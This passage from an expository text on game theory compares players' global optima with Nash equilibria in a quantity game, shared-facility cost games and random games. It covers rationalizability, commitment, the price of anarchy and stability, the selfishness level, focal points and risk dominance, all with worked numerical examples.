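Replacing each player's cost with that player's regret shows this, and it changes only nonstrategic terms. At an equilibrium all regrets are zero, so nobody could be better off. At any other profile somebody has a positive regret, and moving to an equilibrium would help that player and hurt nobody. The argument requires at least one pure equilibrium. The matching game has none, but every finite game has a Pareto-optimal profile, so in the matching game the set of pure equilibria and the set of Pareto-optimal profiles cannot coincide.

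Two games with identical best responses can therefore differ completely in how good their equilibria are for the players. For this reason, *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational* uses "strategic Pareto optimality", a version of efficiency that does not change when one adds nonstrategic terms to the payoffs.

Removing the nonstrategic part of a player's cost does not always make its global optimum an equilibrium. Candogan and colleagues obtain a standard form without this part by subtracting, for each combination of the others' choices, the player's average over its own options. In the quantity game, player 1's average cost over its ten numbers is 31.5y − 195.75. Subtracting it leaves player 1 with two global minimisers, (8, 0) and (1, 9), both at −92.25, and neither is an equilibrium.

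The decomposition explains why a player's best outcome may not be an equilibrium even when the game has a potential. Such a game is a game of common interest plus nonstrategic terms. In the quantity game, the potential P is player 1's cost plus the nonstrategic term 4.5y² − 72y, which depends only on player 2's choice y. P is lowest at two of the equilibria, (4, 5) and (5, 4), but player 1's cost is lowest at (8, 0).

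### How reasoning removes the optimal choice

A player who knows the others' costs can often work out that its global optimum is unattainable. *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior* (Bernheim, 1984) assumes that players treat their opponents' choices as uncertain events and that it is common knowledge that everybody is rational. A choice is "rationalizable" if a player can defend it with beliefs consistent with those assumptions. David Pearce developed the same idea independently.

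We find the rationalizable choices by deleting every choice that is not a best response to anything the others might do. Some of the remaining choices may have been best responses only to deleted choices, so we delete those too, and repeat until nothing changes. In the quantity game, this takes three rounds. The two players have the same best-response table, so we delete the same choices for both.

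| Round | Numbers still possible | Best responses to them | Numbers deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 9 | 1 to 8 | 0 and 9 |
| 2 | 1 to 8 | 2 to 7 | 1 and 8 |
| 3 | 2 to 7 | 3 to 6 | 2 and 7 |
| 4 | 3 to 6 | 3 to 6 | None |

No other number dominates 8 for player 1 in the full game, since 8 is the best response to 0. But player 2 has no reason to choose 0, whatever it expects player 1 to do. Once 0 is eliminated, 7 is better than 8 against every remaining number, so 8 is eliminated in round two. The number 7 is eliminated one round later because ruling it out takes one more step. Player 1 would choose 7 if it expected 1, but player 2 would choose 1 only if it expected 9, which player 1 never has a reason to choose.

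Uncertainty about player 2's choice does not justify choosing 8. Player 1's expected cost depends only on the average of player 2's number, and 8 is optimal only if that average is at most 9/14, or about 0.64. Player 1 must therefore assign some probability to player 2 choosing 0.

Apt gives another example with whole-number choices, a game Harold Hotelling introduced in 1929. Two vendors each choose one of 11 locations along a street, one customer lives at each location, and customers go to the nearest vendor. A vendor gets the most customers, 10 of the 11, when it stands at location 2 and its rival stands at location 1. Eliminating dominated locations removes 1 and 11 in the first round, 2 and 10 in the second, and all but location 6 after five rounds. Both vendors then stand at location 6 and get 5.5 customers each.

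*Comparing the notions of optimality in CP-nets, strategic games and soft constraints* (2007) gives a short proof that deletion never removes an equilibrium. In an equilibrium, every player's choice is a best response to the others' choices, so none of these choices can be the first one deleted. Deletion does not create an equilibrium either, at least in a finite game. If a profile is not an equilibrium, some player has a best response that is strictly better than its current choice, and that best response is not deleted as long as the others' choices remain.

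In an infinite game, deleting strictly dominated strategies can create an equilibrium that the original game did not have. Apt describes a game in which each player names a natural number and receives that number as its payoff. No number is a best response, because a larger one always gives a higher payoff. Deleting every number except 0 in a single step makes all zeros an equilibrium of the reduced game, since no player has another number to choose.

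*The Many Faces of Rationalizability* points out that infinite games have another complication, because Pearce's and Bernheim's procedures for eliminating choices can give different results. Pearce tests whether a choice is a best response by comparing it only with the remaining choices, while Bernheim compares it with all the original choices. In a finite game the two procedures agree, because a best response to surviving choices always survives.

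Which choices can be ruled out also depends on whether a player's belief about the others must be definite. Suppose option A pays 2 against X and 0 against Y, B pays 0 against X and 2 against Y, and C pays 1 against both. C is never a best response to a definite choice, but it is as good as A or B against a fair coin toss between X and Y. Someone looking only for pure equilibria can therefore delete C. If beliefs can be uncertain, C stays, and in finite games repeatedly deleting choices that are never best responses gives the same result as repeatedly deleting strictly dominated choices, as *Learning Rationalizable Equilibria in Multiplayer Games* (2022) shows. This equivalence counts a choice as dominated if a mixture of other choices dominates it and, with three or more players, allows beliefs in which the opponents' choices are correlated.

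### Choices that survive without an equilibrium

Deletion leaves exactly the equilibrium strategies in the quantity game, but not in general. Bernheim's own application is Cournot's model with divisible output, a price that falls linearly, and a constant unit cost. Let *M* be the output a firm would choose if it had the market to itself, which is also its output at its global optimum. If the other firms produce *T* in total, its best response is *M* − *T*/2, or 0 if that is negative.

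With two firms, neither produces more than *M*, so neither produces less than *M*/2. Then neither produces more than 3*M*/4, and the range keeps shrinking until only the equilibrium output, 2*M*/3, is left. With three firms, the other two may together produce 2*M*, and a firm's best response to that is 0. The range from 0 to *M* therefore never shrinks, and the monopoly output is never ruled out.

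The same contrast occurs when players choose whole numbers. Suppose a third player joins the quantity game, so that player 1's cost is 4.5x² + 7x(y + z) − 72x, and the other players' costs have the same form. Each player's best response to the others' total is the same as before for totals up to 9 and is 0 for higher totals. Only the number 9 is never a best response, so every number from 0 to 8 survives. Yet the game has just one pure equilibrium, in which all three players choose 3.

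A player in this game can defend choosing 8 without contradicting itself. It may expect both of the others to choose 0, because each of them expects its two opponents to choose at least 10 units in total. These expectations cannot all be right. But Bernheim holds that rationality requires only consistent beliefs, and that expecting an equilibrium is a further assumption about psychology. On this view, a choice can be rational even if it appears in no equilibrium.

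### Aiming for the optimum and committing first

In the two-player quantity game, a player does badly by aiming for its own optimum. If both players choose 8, each has a cost of 160, which is far higher than in any equilibrium and higher than the 0 that either could guarantee by choosing 0. If player 2 instead chooses one of its equilibrium strategies, player 1's cost is between 24 and 97.5 higher when it chooses 8 than when it chooses its best response.

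Player 1 could do much better than in equilibrium if it could fix its number first and player 2 saw that number before responding. Player 1 would then have to consider only ten outcomes, one for each of its numbers.

| Player 1 commits to | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 2 responds with | 8 | 7 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Player 1's cost | 0 | −18.5 | −42 | −49.5 | −76 | −107.5 | −144 | −136.5 | −176 | −220.5 |

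Player 1 would commit to 9, at a cost of −220.5. In the simultaneous game, 8 strictly dominates 9, so committing to 9 helps player 1 only because player 2 responds by cutting its own number to 1. The commitment has to be binding, because once player 2 has chosen 1, player 1 would rather have chosen 7, at a cost of −234.5.

The numbers that player 1 would choose under the three notions do not overlap.

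| | Profile | Player 1's cost | Player 2's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1's global optimum | (8, 0) | −288 | 0 |
| Player 1 moves first | (9, 1) | −220.5 | −4.5 |
| Player 1's best equilibrium | (6, 3) | −144 | −49.5 |
| Player 1's worst equilibrium | (3, 6) | −49.5 | −144 |

When the follower's best responses are unique, as they are here, a first mover does at least as well as in any pure equilibrium, because it can commit to its part of that equilibrium, but it can never do better than its global optimum. If player 1's upper limit were 10, it would commit to 10 and player 2 would respond with 0. Player 1 would then be the only producer, but its cost would be −270 rather than −288, because it would have to overproduce to keep player 2 out.

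A player gains nothing by committing to a choice when the other player's choice does not depend on it. In the knapsack game, player 2 takes item 1 whatever player 1 does, so player 1 can do no better than to take item 1 too, which gives the same payoff of 2 as in equilibrium.

### A shared facility that nobody uses

With more than two players, one player can prevent the others' favourite outcome from being an equilibrium. Suppose *n* players each need a facility. Each can either use a common one, whose total cost of 1 + ε is split equally among its users, or build their own, which costs player *i* an amount 1/*i*. Assume 0 < ε < 1/(*n* − 1).

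If everybody shares, each player pays (1 + ε)/n. For players 1 to n − 1, this is less than the cost of a private facility, and no other profile is cheaper. Everybody sharing is therefore the unique global optimum of every player except player *n*, who would pay only 1/n for a private facility.

Yet the only pure equilibrium is for every player to build a private facility. Suppose that *k* players share the common facility. They have different numbers, so at least one of them is numbered *k* or higher. That player could build its own facility for at most 1/k, which is less than its share of (1 + ε)/k, so it leaves. Therefore no group of sharers is stable. If nobody shares, a player who switched to the common facility would have to pay all of 1 + ε, while its private facility costs at most 1, so the equilibrium is strict.

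With four players and ε = 0.2, the common facility costs 1.2, and the group unravels as follows.

| Players sharing | Each pays | Player who leaves | Cost of its own facility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 0.30 | 4 | 0.25 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0.40 | 3 | 0.33 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.60 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1.20 | 1 | 1.00 |

Player 4 saves 0.05 by leaving. Player 1 ends up paying 1 instead of 0.30. The same steps amount to repeatedly deleting dominated choices. Sharing is strictly dominated for player 4, then for player 3 once player 4 has left, and so on, until no player has a reason to share.

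This game satisfies both of the main conditions that guarantee a pure equilibrium. It is a congestion game, so it has a potential function, and sharing becomes more attractive as more players share, so best responses preserve the order. If everybody starts by sharing and players then choose best responses, they move down to the greatest equilibrium, which here is also the least. Neither condition guarantees that players will like the equilibrium.

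The result is also sensitive to the cost of player 4's private facility. If that cost were 0.31 instead of 0.25, player 4 would prefer to pay 0.30 to share, and everybody sharing would become a strict equilibrium. Everybody building alone would remain one.

### When the optimum is an equilibrium

A player's global optimum is an equilibrium exactly when every other player's choice in it is a best response. Several conditions ensure this.

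If all players have the same cost function, they have the same global optimum, which is an equilibrium because nobody can gain by leaving it. The game may also have other, worse equilibria. A profile that all players agree is best is an equilibrium even if they disagree about the rest. The minimum-effort game is an example, and the difficulty there is getting everybody to expect the best outcome.

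If a player's cost depends only on its own choice, every profile in which it makes its best choice is a global optimum for that player. Any pure equilibrium that exists is therefore a global optimum for it. A player with a strictly dominant choice makes that choice both in its global optimum and in every equilibrium, but the other players' equilibrium choices may not be the ones that are best for it. This happens to both players in the prisoner's dilemma.

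The other players' dominant choices may also happen to be the ones that the player's global optimum requires. In the knapsack game, suppose that item 2 is worth 6 to player 2 instead of 2, and that player 1's payoffs stay the same. Taking item 2 then gives player 2 a payoff of 5 or 6, while taking item 1 gives it 3 or 4. Item 2 is now dominant for player 2, so both players take it in the only equilibrium, and player 1 gets its maximum of 7.

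A player's global optimum is very unlikely to be an equilibrium when the players' interests are directly opposed. If one player's gain is always the other's loss, player 1's global optimum is the worst possible outcome for player 2. Player 2 stays there only if all its other options are equally bad, which means that player 1's choice gives player 1 the maximum whatever player 2 does. Hotelling's vendors, who divide a fixed number of customers, have no such choice, because a vendor left with one customer out of 11 can always get more by moving.

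### How often the two agree in random games

Random payoffs give a baseline for how common agreement is. Take a game with independent random payoffs, as before, in which *n* players have *m* choices each. Player 1's payoffs alone determine its favourite profile, and they carry no information about the other players' payoffs. Each of the n − 1 others is therefore playing a best response there with probability 1/m, independently of the rest. The chance that player 1's favourite profile is an equilibrium is

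(1/m)ⁿ⁻¹ = m^−(n−1).

For two players with ten choices each, this is 10%. For ten players with two choices each, it is 1 in 512.

The player's own part has a better chance of appearing in some equilibrium. With two players, let *a* be player 1's choice in its favourite profile. Player 2 has a single best response to *a*. With probability 1/m, this is the choice that player 1 was hoping for, and the favourite profile is an equilibrium. Otherwise it is some other choice, to which *a* is player 1's best response with probability 1/m. Altogether, the chance that *a* is an equilibrium strategy is

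1/m + (1 − 1/m)(1/m) = 2/m − 1/m².

With ten choices this is 19%, almost twice the 10% for a choice picked at random. So in a random game as large as the quantity game, a player's choice in its global optimum is not part of any equilibrium about four times out of five. The formulas require independence. If both players always receive the same payoff, player 1's favourite profile is always an equilibrium. In a zero-sum game without ties, that profile is never an equilibrium, although player 1's choice in it may still be part of one.

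### Discrete and continuous choices

Most of the reasons why a player's global optimum may not be an equilibrium also apply when choices can be fractional. In the quantity game with fractions allowed, player 1's global minimiser is still (8, 0), while the only equilibrium is (4.5, 4.5). A first mover would still choose 9. Nonstrategic terms also still cancel out of best responses. The proof about them carries over to compact strategy sets and continuous costs if the penalty of 1 is replaced by the squared distance between the others' choices and *b*.

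Deletion also works when players can choose fractions. Bernheim proves that some choices always survive if strategy sets are compact and payoffs are continuous. In the relaxed quantity game, round one leaves the numbers from 1 to 8, and round two leaves those from about 1.78 to 7.22, so 8 is deleted in round two, as before. But the range keeps shrinking towards 4.5, by a factor of 7/9 per round, whereas with integers it stops at 3 to 6.

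The shared-cost game depends more on indivisible choices, because each player is either in or out and each departure raises the remaining players' shares by a discrete amount. The probabilities for random games also assume a finite number of choices, and they fall towards zero as that number grows.

However, restricting choices to integers can also keep a player's global optimum an equilibrium when the players' preferences differ slightly. Suppose player 1 chooses x and has cost (x − 4)² + (y − 4)², while player 2 chooses y and has cost (y − 4 − δ)². Player 1's global minimiser is (4, 4). If fractional choices are allowed, the only equilibrium is (4, 4 + δ), which equals player 1's minimiser only if δ = 0. If choices must be integers, player 2 still chooses 4 when δ is between −½ and ½, so (4, 4) remains an equilibrium.

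## Comparing one equilibrium with another

When a player's favourite outcome is not an equilibrium, the practical question is how good the available equilibria are. The quantity game has four equilibria, and the players disagree about which is best. An outside observer's ranking depends on the standard used.

### Pareto comparison, totals and the worse-off player

The table lists payoffs, which are the earlier costs with their signs reversed.

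| Equilibrium (x, y) | Player 1 | Player 2 | Total | Worse-off player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 6) | 49.5 | 144 | 193.5 | 49.5 |
| (4, 5) | 76 | 107.5 | 183.5 | 76 |
| (5, 4) | 107.5 | 76 | 183.5 | 76 |
| (6, 3) | 144 | 49.5 | 193.5 | 49.5 |

The least controversial standard is Pareto comparison, under which a better outcome must leave nobody worse off. It does not rank any of the four equilibria above another, because player 1 gains and player 2 loses at every step down the table. In the four-player shared-cost game, however, universal sharing and universal building are both equilibria when player 4's own facility costs 0.31, and sharing is the better one by this standard because every player pays less.

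No equilibrium of the quantity game is Pareto-better than another, but at each one, both players would gain if they both cut their numbers by one. Moving from (4, 5) to (3, 4) raises their payoffs to 91.5 and 132, and moving from (3, 6) to (2, 5) raises them to 56 and 177.5. Neither (3, 4) nor (2, 5) is an equilibrium.

Adding up the payoffs gives a ranking of all profiles. If s is the sum of the two numbers, the total payoff is

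72s − 4.5s² − 5xy.

In all four equilibria s is 9, so the total payoff differs only through the product xy. The product is 18 at (3, 6) and (6, 3) and 20 at (4, 5) and (5, 4), so the total is 10 higher at the more unequal pairs. By the same formula, the social optimum has s = 8 and xy = 0. It is therefore one player's global optimum, (8, 0) or (0, 8), where that player gets 288 and the other gets 0.

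Someone who cares most about the worse-off player would rank the equilibria the other way round. That player gets 76 at (4, 5) and (5, 4) but only 49.5 at the other two. The best profile by this standard is (3, 3), where each player gets 112.5.

Roughgarden and Tardos (2007), in *Introduction to the Inefficiency of Equilibria*, say that Pareto comparison suits payoffs that only express a player's preferences, while totals suit concrete quantities such as money or network delay. If payoffs are money and the players can make binding payments to each other, a higher total can benefit everybody. For example, if they agree on (6, 3) instead of (5, 4) and player 1 pays 30 to player 2, player 1 ends up with 114 instead of 107.5, and player 2 with 79.5 instead of 76. Without such payments, player 2 would prefer (5, 4).

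### The price of anarchy and the price of stability

Two ratios measure how far equilibria fall short of the social optimum. With payoffs, the price of anarchy is the optimal total divided by the total in the worst equilibrium, and the price of stability is the optimal total divided by the total in the best equilibrium. With costs, the equilibrium total goes on top, so that both ratios are at least 1. In the quantity game they are

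price of anarchy = 288/183.5 ≈ 1.57

price of stability = 288/193.5 ≈ 1.49.

If outcomes are judged by the worse-off player's payoff instead of the total, the optimum is 112.5, and the ratios become 112.5/49.5 ≈ 2.27 and 112.5/76 ≈ 1.48. The equilibria with the highest total payoff are the worst by this measure.

In *Worst-case Equilibria*, Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou (1999) introduced the price of anarchy under the name "coordination ratio". Earlier research had compared the optimum with the best equilibrium, but they thought this comparison assumed some implicit coordination. They wanted to measure what a system loses when its users do not coordinate at all. A price of anarchy near 1 means that even the worst equilibrium is nearly optimal, so central control would help little.

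In their model, each user sends some traffic over one of several parallel links, and the delay on a link equals its load. They defined social cost as the expected load on the busiest link, rather than the sum of the users' costs. They proved that with two identical links, the worst ratio of equilibrium to optimal social cost is 3/2. Two users with one unit of traffic each reach this ratio when each chooses a link by tossing a fair coin. They choose the same link half the time, so the expected maximum load is 1.5, compared with 1 if they used separate links.

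This example depends on randomising, because in every pure equilibrium the two users take separate links. For pure equilibria on *m* identical links, Gairing and colleagues report a price of anarchy of 2 − 2/(m + 1), or 4/3 for two links. Four users with loads of 2, 2, 1 and 1 can reach 4/3. The best arrangement puts a load of 3 on each link. If the two heavy users share one link and the two light users share the other, the maximum load is 4. Nobody gains by moving, since a heavy user who switched links would still face a load of 4.

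Andreas Schulz and Nicolas Stier Moses introduced the price of stability in *On the performance of user equilibria in traffic networks* (2003), a study of roads with limited capacity. In *Selfish Routing in Capacitated Networks*, Correa, Schulz and Stier Moses (2003) explain that the best equilibrium deserves separate attention because capacity limits can create several equilibria, some far from efficient, while the best one is as efficient as in the model without capacities.

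The term "price of stability" comes from *The Price of Stability for Network Design with Fair Cost Allocation*, by Anshelevich, Dasgupta and colleagues. They consider a designer who proposes a plan that each user may accept or abandon. The best equilibrium is then the best plan that no user would abandon alone, and the price of stability measures how much is lost by requiring stability. Roughgarden and Tardos note that this interpretation fits pure equilibria better than mixed ones, because a mixed equilibrium may randomise over outcomes that are not themselves equilibria. A bound on the price of stability is a weaker guarantee than one on the price of anarchy, because it covers only the best equilibrium.

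### How the two prices grow when players share costs

The price of anarchy and the price of stability can differ greatly. Suppose *n* players each need one of two facilities, and the users of a facility split its cost equally. One facility costs 1 + ε, for some small ε > 0, and the other costs *n*. If everybody uses the cheaper facility, the total cost is optimal and nobody gains by switching. If everybody uses the other, each pays 1, and a player who switched alone would pay 1 + ε. Both outcomes are therefore equilibria. The price of stability is 1, but the price of anarchy is n/(1 + ε), which approaches *n* as ε shrinks.

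In such cost-sharing games, no equilibrium can cost more than *n* times the optimum. Each player could switch to the facilities it uses in the optimum and, at worst, pay their full cost alone. That cost is at most the total cost of the optimum, so no player pays more than this total in equilibrium.

The earlier shared-cost game, in which player *i* can build a private facility for 1/*i*, has a high price of stability as well. Sharing is optimal, at a total cost of 1 + ε, but in the only equilibrium everybody builds alone, at a total cost of

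H(n) = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n.

With four players and ε = 0.2, the totals are 2.08 and 1.2, a ratio of 1.74. As ε approaches zero, the ratio approaches H(n), which grows slowly but without limit. H(n) is about 2.9 for 10 players, 5.2 for 100 and 14.4 for a million.

Anshelevich and colleagues prove that no game of this kind has a price of stability above H(n). Let each facility *e*, or each link in a network, have a fixed cost cₑ that its nₑ users split equally. Rosenthal's potential for congestion games is then

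P = Σₑ cₑ(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/nₑ), summed over the facilities in use.

The proof compares P with the total cost C, the sum of cₑ over the same facilities:

1. Each bracket is at least 1 and at most H(n). In every profile, therefore, C ≤ P ≤ H(n) · C.
2. Start at the social optimum, with total cost C\*. There P is at most H(n) · C\*.
3. Let players make moves that lower their own costs, one at a time, until nobody wants to move. Each move lowers P, so P is still at most H(n) · C\* at the equilibrium where they stop.
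4. The total cost of that equilibrium is at most P, and therefore at most H(n) · C\*.

In the four-player example, P starts at 1.2 × 2.083 = 2.5. Players 4, 3, 2 and 1 then leave in turn, saving 0.05, 0.07, 0.10 and 0.20. This lowers P to 2.083, which equals the total cost of the equilibrium. The total cost has risen from 1.2 to 2.083, although every move benefited the player who made it.

The bound can be lower for networks whose links work in both directions. *On the Price of Stability for Undirected Network Design*, by Christodoulou, Chung and colleagues, shows that the price of stability is exactly 4/3 for two players, compared with H(2) = 1.5, and between 1.54 and 1.65 for three players, compared with H(3) ≈ 1.83. Unequal cost shares can raise the price of stability. If users pay in proportion to their weights, the potential argument fails, and Anshelevich and colleagues construct games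 whose price of stability grows in proportion to the number of players.

### Constants that change the ratios

Suppose every player in the quantity game receives an extra 100 whatever anyone chooses. This nonstrategic term leaves the equilibria and the social optimum unchanged but lowers both ratios. A fixed charge raises them.

| Added to each player's payoff | Optimal total | Worst equilibrium | Best equilibrium | Price of anarchy | Price of stability |
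|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 288 | 183.5 | 193.5 | 1.57 | 1.49 |
| 100 | 488 | 383.5 | 393.5 | 1.27 | 1.24 |
| −90 | 108 | 3.5 | 13.5 | 30.9 | 8 |

The worst equilibrium is 104.5 below the optimum in every row. Only the level from which the ratio measures that loss has changed.

The ratios make sense only for positive totals, and authors sometimes add a constant to obtain them. Lecture notes from MIT recommend adding a suitably large constant to all costs, since this does not affect the equilibria. Dragotto and Scatamacchia assume positive totals "without loss of generality". This is harmless when the aim is to find or rank equilibria, but the ratios depend on the size of the constant.

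*Invariant Price of Anarchy* (Shilov, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an access road that every driver must use before choosing a route. A longer delay on that road moves the price of anarchy closer to 1 without changing anyone's route. To avoid this, the paper measures each player's gain relative to a reference point, such as the cost at which a driver would stay at home.

In the quantity game, the payoff from producing nothing is a natural reference point. It is 0 in the original game, so 1.57 and 1.49 already measure gains. If players receive the extra 100 even when they produce nothing, the reference point rises to 100, and subtracting it restores the original ratios. The same applies to an unavoidable charge of 90. If players could avoid the charge by producing nothing, the equilibria would change, because player 1 would not pay 90 to earn 49.5 at (3, 6).

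The choice of reference point is still a judgement. It could also be the status quo or a minimum level of service, and each can give a different ratio, so a price of anarchy of 1.3 in one model is comparable with 1.6 in another only if both models use the same kind of reference point.

### Adding up different people's gains

Adding payoffs also assumes that one unit is worth the same to every player. Doubling all of player 1's payoffs does not change its best responses, but the total becomes 243 at (3, 6) and 337.5 at (6, 3). The equilibrium (3, 6), previously one of the two best, is now the worst of the four. The optimal total doubles to 576, so the price of anarchy rises to 2.37 and the price of stability to 1.71.

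Shilov, Nax and Bolognani (2026), in *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness*, point out that the standard theory of choice under risk fixes each player's payoffs only up to that player's own unit and zero point. Predicting behaviour requires no comparison of payoffs between players, so they regard any such comparison as the analyst's added assumption. They propose multiplying the players' gains over a reference point instead of adding them. Changing one player's unit then multiplies every product by the same factor, so the ratios between products stay the same.

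In the quantity game, the product is 7,128 at (3, 6) and (6, 3) and 8,170 at (4, 5) and (5, 4), so it favours the more equal pairs. The highest product is 12,656, at (3, 3), which is 1.78 times the product at the first two pairs and 1.55 times the product at the other two. At (8, 0), where the total is highest, the product is zero because player 2 gains nothing. Using the product avoids the need to choose a common unit, but it strongly favours outcomes in which everybody gains something.

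Suppose each of *n* players chooses one resource, and the users of a resource split its value equally. Shilov and colleagues' theorem implies that in every equilibrium, the geometric mean of the players' payoffs (the *n*th root of their product) is at least half its largest possible value.

The choice of measure can affect policy. Shilov and colleagues (2025) consider two travellers, one more sensitive to time and the other to money, and a possible toll of 4 on a congested road. With the toll, the price of anarchy rises from 1.055 to 1.086 when measured by total gains, falls from 1.134 to 1.057 when measured by their product, and stays at 1.143 when measured by the worse-off traveller's gain. In a simulation of Zurich with 14,178 trips, raising the toll within part of the tested range greatly improved efficiency by the first measure, but no toll in the tested range did better than having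 none by the worst-off measure.

These figures compare equilibrium behaviour under a given toll with the best possible assignment of routes under the same toll. A toll that lowers the price of anarchy can therefore still leave travellers worse off if it makes the best assignment worse.

### How much concern for others would be enough

Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, ask how much players would have to care about the total payoff for a social optimum to become an equilibrium. They add α times this total to each player's own payoff and define the selfishness level as the smallest α that makes a social optimum an equilibrium, or the limit of such values if there is no smallest one. Adding a constant to all payoffs or multiplying them all by the same positive number does not change the selfishness level.

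At the social optimum (8, 0) of the quantity game, player 1 has no reason to move, but player 2 would gain 11.5 by choosing 1, which would lower the total by 44.5. To prevent this, α must be at least 11.5/44.5, or about 0.26. Player 2 would gain slightly more, 14, by choosing 2, but this would lower the total by 98, so a smaller α prevents it. The selfishness level is therefore about 0.26.

The selfishness level can be low even when the price of stability is high. In the shared-cost game, player *n* saves only ε/n by leaving the common facility, while the total cost rises by 1/n. Nobody else wants to leave first, so the selfishness level is ε. As ε approaches zero, so does the selfishness level, but the price of stability approaches its maximum of H(n). The loss is large because one departure leads to the next, so the small concern for others that prevents the first departure is enough to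 keep everybody sharing.

Apt and Schäfer prove that the selfishness level is finite in every finite game with an ordinal potential. In Cournot's model with divisible output, it is infinite. Total profit is nearly flat around its maximum, so a firm that raises its output slightly above its share of the social optimum gains much more than the group loses. No finite weight α on total profit is enough to deter every such increase. Firms that must produce whole units cannot make such small changes.

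### The quality of equilibria in random games

The price of anarchy and the price of stability describe only the worst and best equilibria. Roughgarden and Tardos wrote in 2007 that nobody had yet successfully analysed a "typical" equilibrium. Quattropani and Scarsini (2020), in *Efficiency of Equilibria in Games with Random Payoffs*, do so for games with independent random payoffs and two options per player. They study the average payoff per player as the number of players grows.

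If ties have probability zero, any pure equilibria of a large game have nearly the same average payoff. In an equilibrium, each player's payoff is the larger of two draws, one for its current choice and one for the alternative. The average over many players is therefore close to the expected value of the larger draw. For payoffs uniform between 0 and 1, this is 2/3, compared with 1/2 for an ordinary profile. The social optimum is about 0.815 by Quattropani and Scarsini's formula, so the price of anarchy and the price of stability are both about 1.22.

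With ties, almost all of the many equilibria still have nearly the same average payoff, but the best and worst can be very different. Quattropani and Scarsini work out the case where each payoff is 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise. For *p* = ½, the average payoffs approach the following values.

| | Average payoff per player |
|---|---|
| Social optimum | 1 |
| Best equilibrium | 1 |
| Typical equilibrium | 0.667 |
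| Worst equilibrium | 0.227 |

The price of stability is therefore about 1 and the price of anarchy about 4.40, while the optimum is 1.5 times as high as a typical equilibrium. Setting p = ½ is the same as picking a game at random from all those with payoffs of 0 and 1, so these values hold approximately for almost every such game with many players.

The typical value of 2/3 follows from counting. A player's current payoff and its payoff from switching form four equally likely pairs. The player would not gain by switching in three of them, and has a current payoff of 1 in two of those three. For other values of *p*, the same reasoning gives a typical average of p/(1 − p + p²).

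The worst equilibria become worse when payoffs of 1 are rarer. A profile in which every player gets 0 is an equilibrium if each would still get 0 after switching alone. The expected number of such equilibria among *n* players is (2(1 − p)²)ⁿ, which grows with *n* when *p* is below about 0.293. The worst equilibrium then has an average payoff close to 0, and the price of anarchy grows without limit. At p = 0.2, the typical equilibrium still has an average payoff of about 0.24, slightly more than the 0.2 of an ordinary profile.

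## Which equilibrium players reach

Ranking equilibria by quality does not tell us which one the players will reach. An equilibrium is stable once everybody expects it, but when a game has several, each player must guess which one the others expect. Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, calls this problem strategic uncertainty. Most refinements of Nash's concept do not address it, because they only test whether players should keep to an equilibrium they already expect. All four equilibria of the quantity game are strict, so they pass such tests. Yet if player 1 expects (6, 3) and player 2 expects (3, 6), both choose 6 and each has a cost of −18, which is worse than in any equilibrium.

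### Focal points

Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people often coordinate by using details that the payoffs leave out. He asked people where and when they would try to meet somebody in New York if the two could not communicate. A majority chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Schelling called such a conspicuous solution a focal point.

Numbers can be focal too. In one experiment that Crawford describes, players in groups of nine each chose an integer from 1 to 7, and their payoffs depended only on how close their choice was to the group's median. All nine choosing the same number was an equilibrium, equally good whichever number it was, and the players seem to have used the numbers' labels to agree on one. To avoid this, Goeree and Holt (2005), in *An experimental study of costly coordination*, had participants choose a number between 110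 and 170, a range without an obvious choice such as 50 or 100.

Coordination is harder when the players prefer different equilibria, a situation Schelling called "tacit bargaining". Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2019) explain that he saw such games as simple models of real bargaining, including bargaining in which the parties can talk. The simplest examples have the same structure as the battle of the sexes. The choice between (4, 5) and (5, 4) in the quantity game is similar, since each player wants the larger number. The cost functions don't determine which of the two equilibria the players reach, but a conspicuous fact, such as which firm entered the market first, might.

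### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

In 1988, John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed a theory that selects an equilibrium from the payoffs alone, using two main criteria that can conflict. Devetag and Ortmann, in *When and Why?*, give an example from experiments by Cooper, DeJong, Forsythe and Ross. Two players each choose a risky or a safe option. The table shows a player's own payoff.

| | Other chooses risky | Other chooses safe |
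|---|---|---|
| **Own choice risky** | 1,000 | 0 |
| **Own choice safe** | 800 | 800 |

Economists call this kind of game a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all cooperate, but can each catch a rabbit alone. The game is in equilibrium when both players choose the risky option, and also when both choose the safe one. The risky equilibrium payoff-dominates the safe one, meaning that both players get more from it.

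Risk dominance compares what players lose by deviating. A player who unilaterally deviates from the risky equilibrium loses 200, while one who unilaterally deviates from the safe equilibrium loses 800. The risk-dominant equilibrium is the one with the larger product of the two players' losses. Here that is the safe equilibrium, with a product of 640,000 compared with 40,000 for the risky one. A player should choose the risky option only if the other player will choose it with a probability above 80%, while the safe option is the better choice if the probability that the other player will choose it is above only 20%.

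Harsanyi and Selten gave payoff dominance priority over risk dominance, so their theory selects the risky equilibrium in this game. Payoff dominance cannot rank the equilibria of the quantity game, since none Pareto-dominates another. To compare (4, 5) with (3, 6) by risk dominance, we restrict each player to the two quantities it chooses in those equilibria.

| Equilibrium | Deviation | Cost before | Cost after | Loss |
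|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 5) | Player 1 switches to 3 | −76 | −70.5 | 5.5 |
| (4, 5) | Player 2 switches to 6 | −107.5 | −102 | 5.5 |
| (3, 6) | Player 1 switches to 4 | −49.5 | −48 | 1.5 |
| (3, 6) | Player 2 switches to 5 | −144 | −142.5 | 1.5 |

The product is 30.25 for (4, 5) and 2.25 for (3, 6), so (4, 5) risk-dominates (3, 6) despite its higher total cost. Player 1 prefers 4 to 3 whenever it thinks player 2 has more than a 1.5/7 chance, or about 21%, of choosing 5 instead of 6. By the same method, (4, 5) also risk-dominates (6, 3), because each player's loss is 16 at (4, 5) and 12 at (6, 3).

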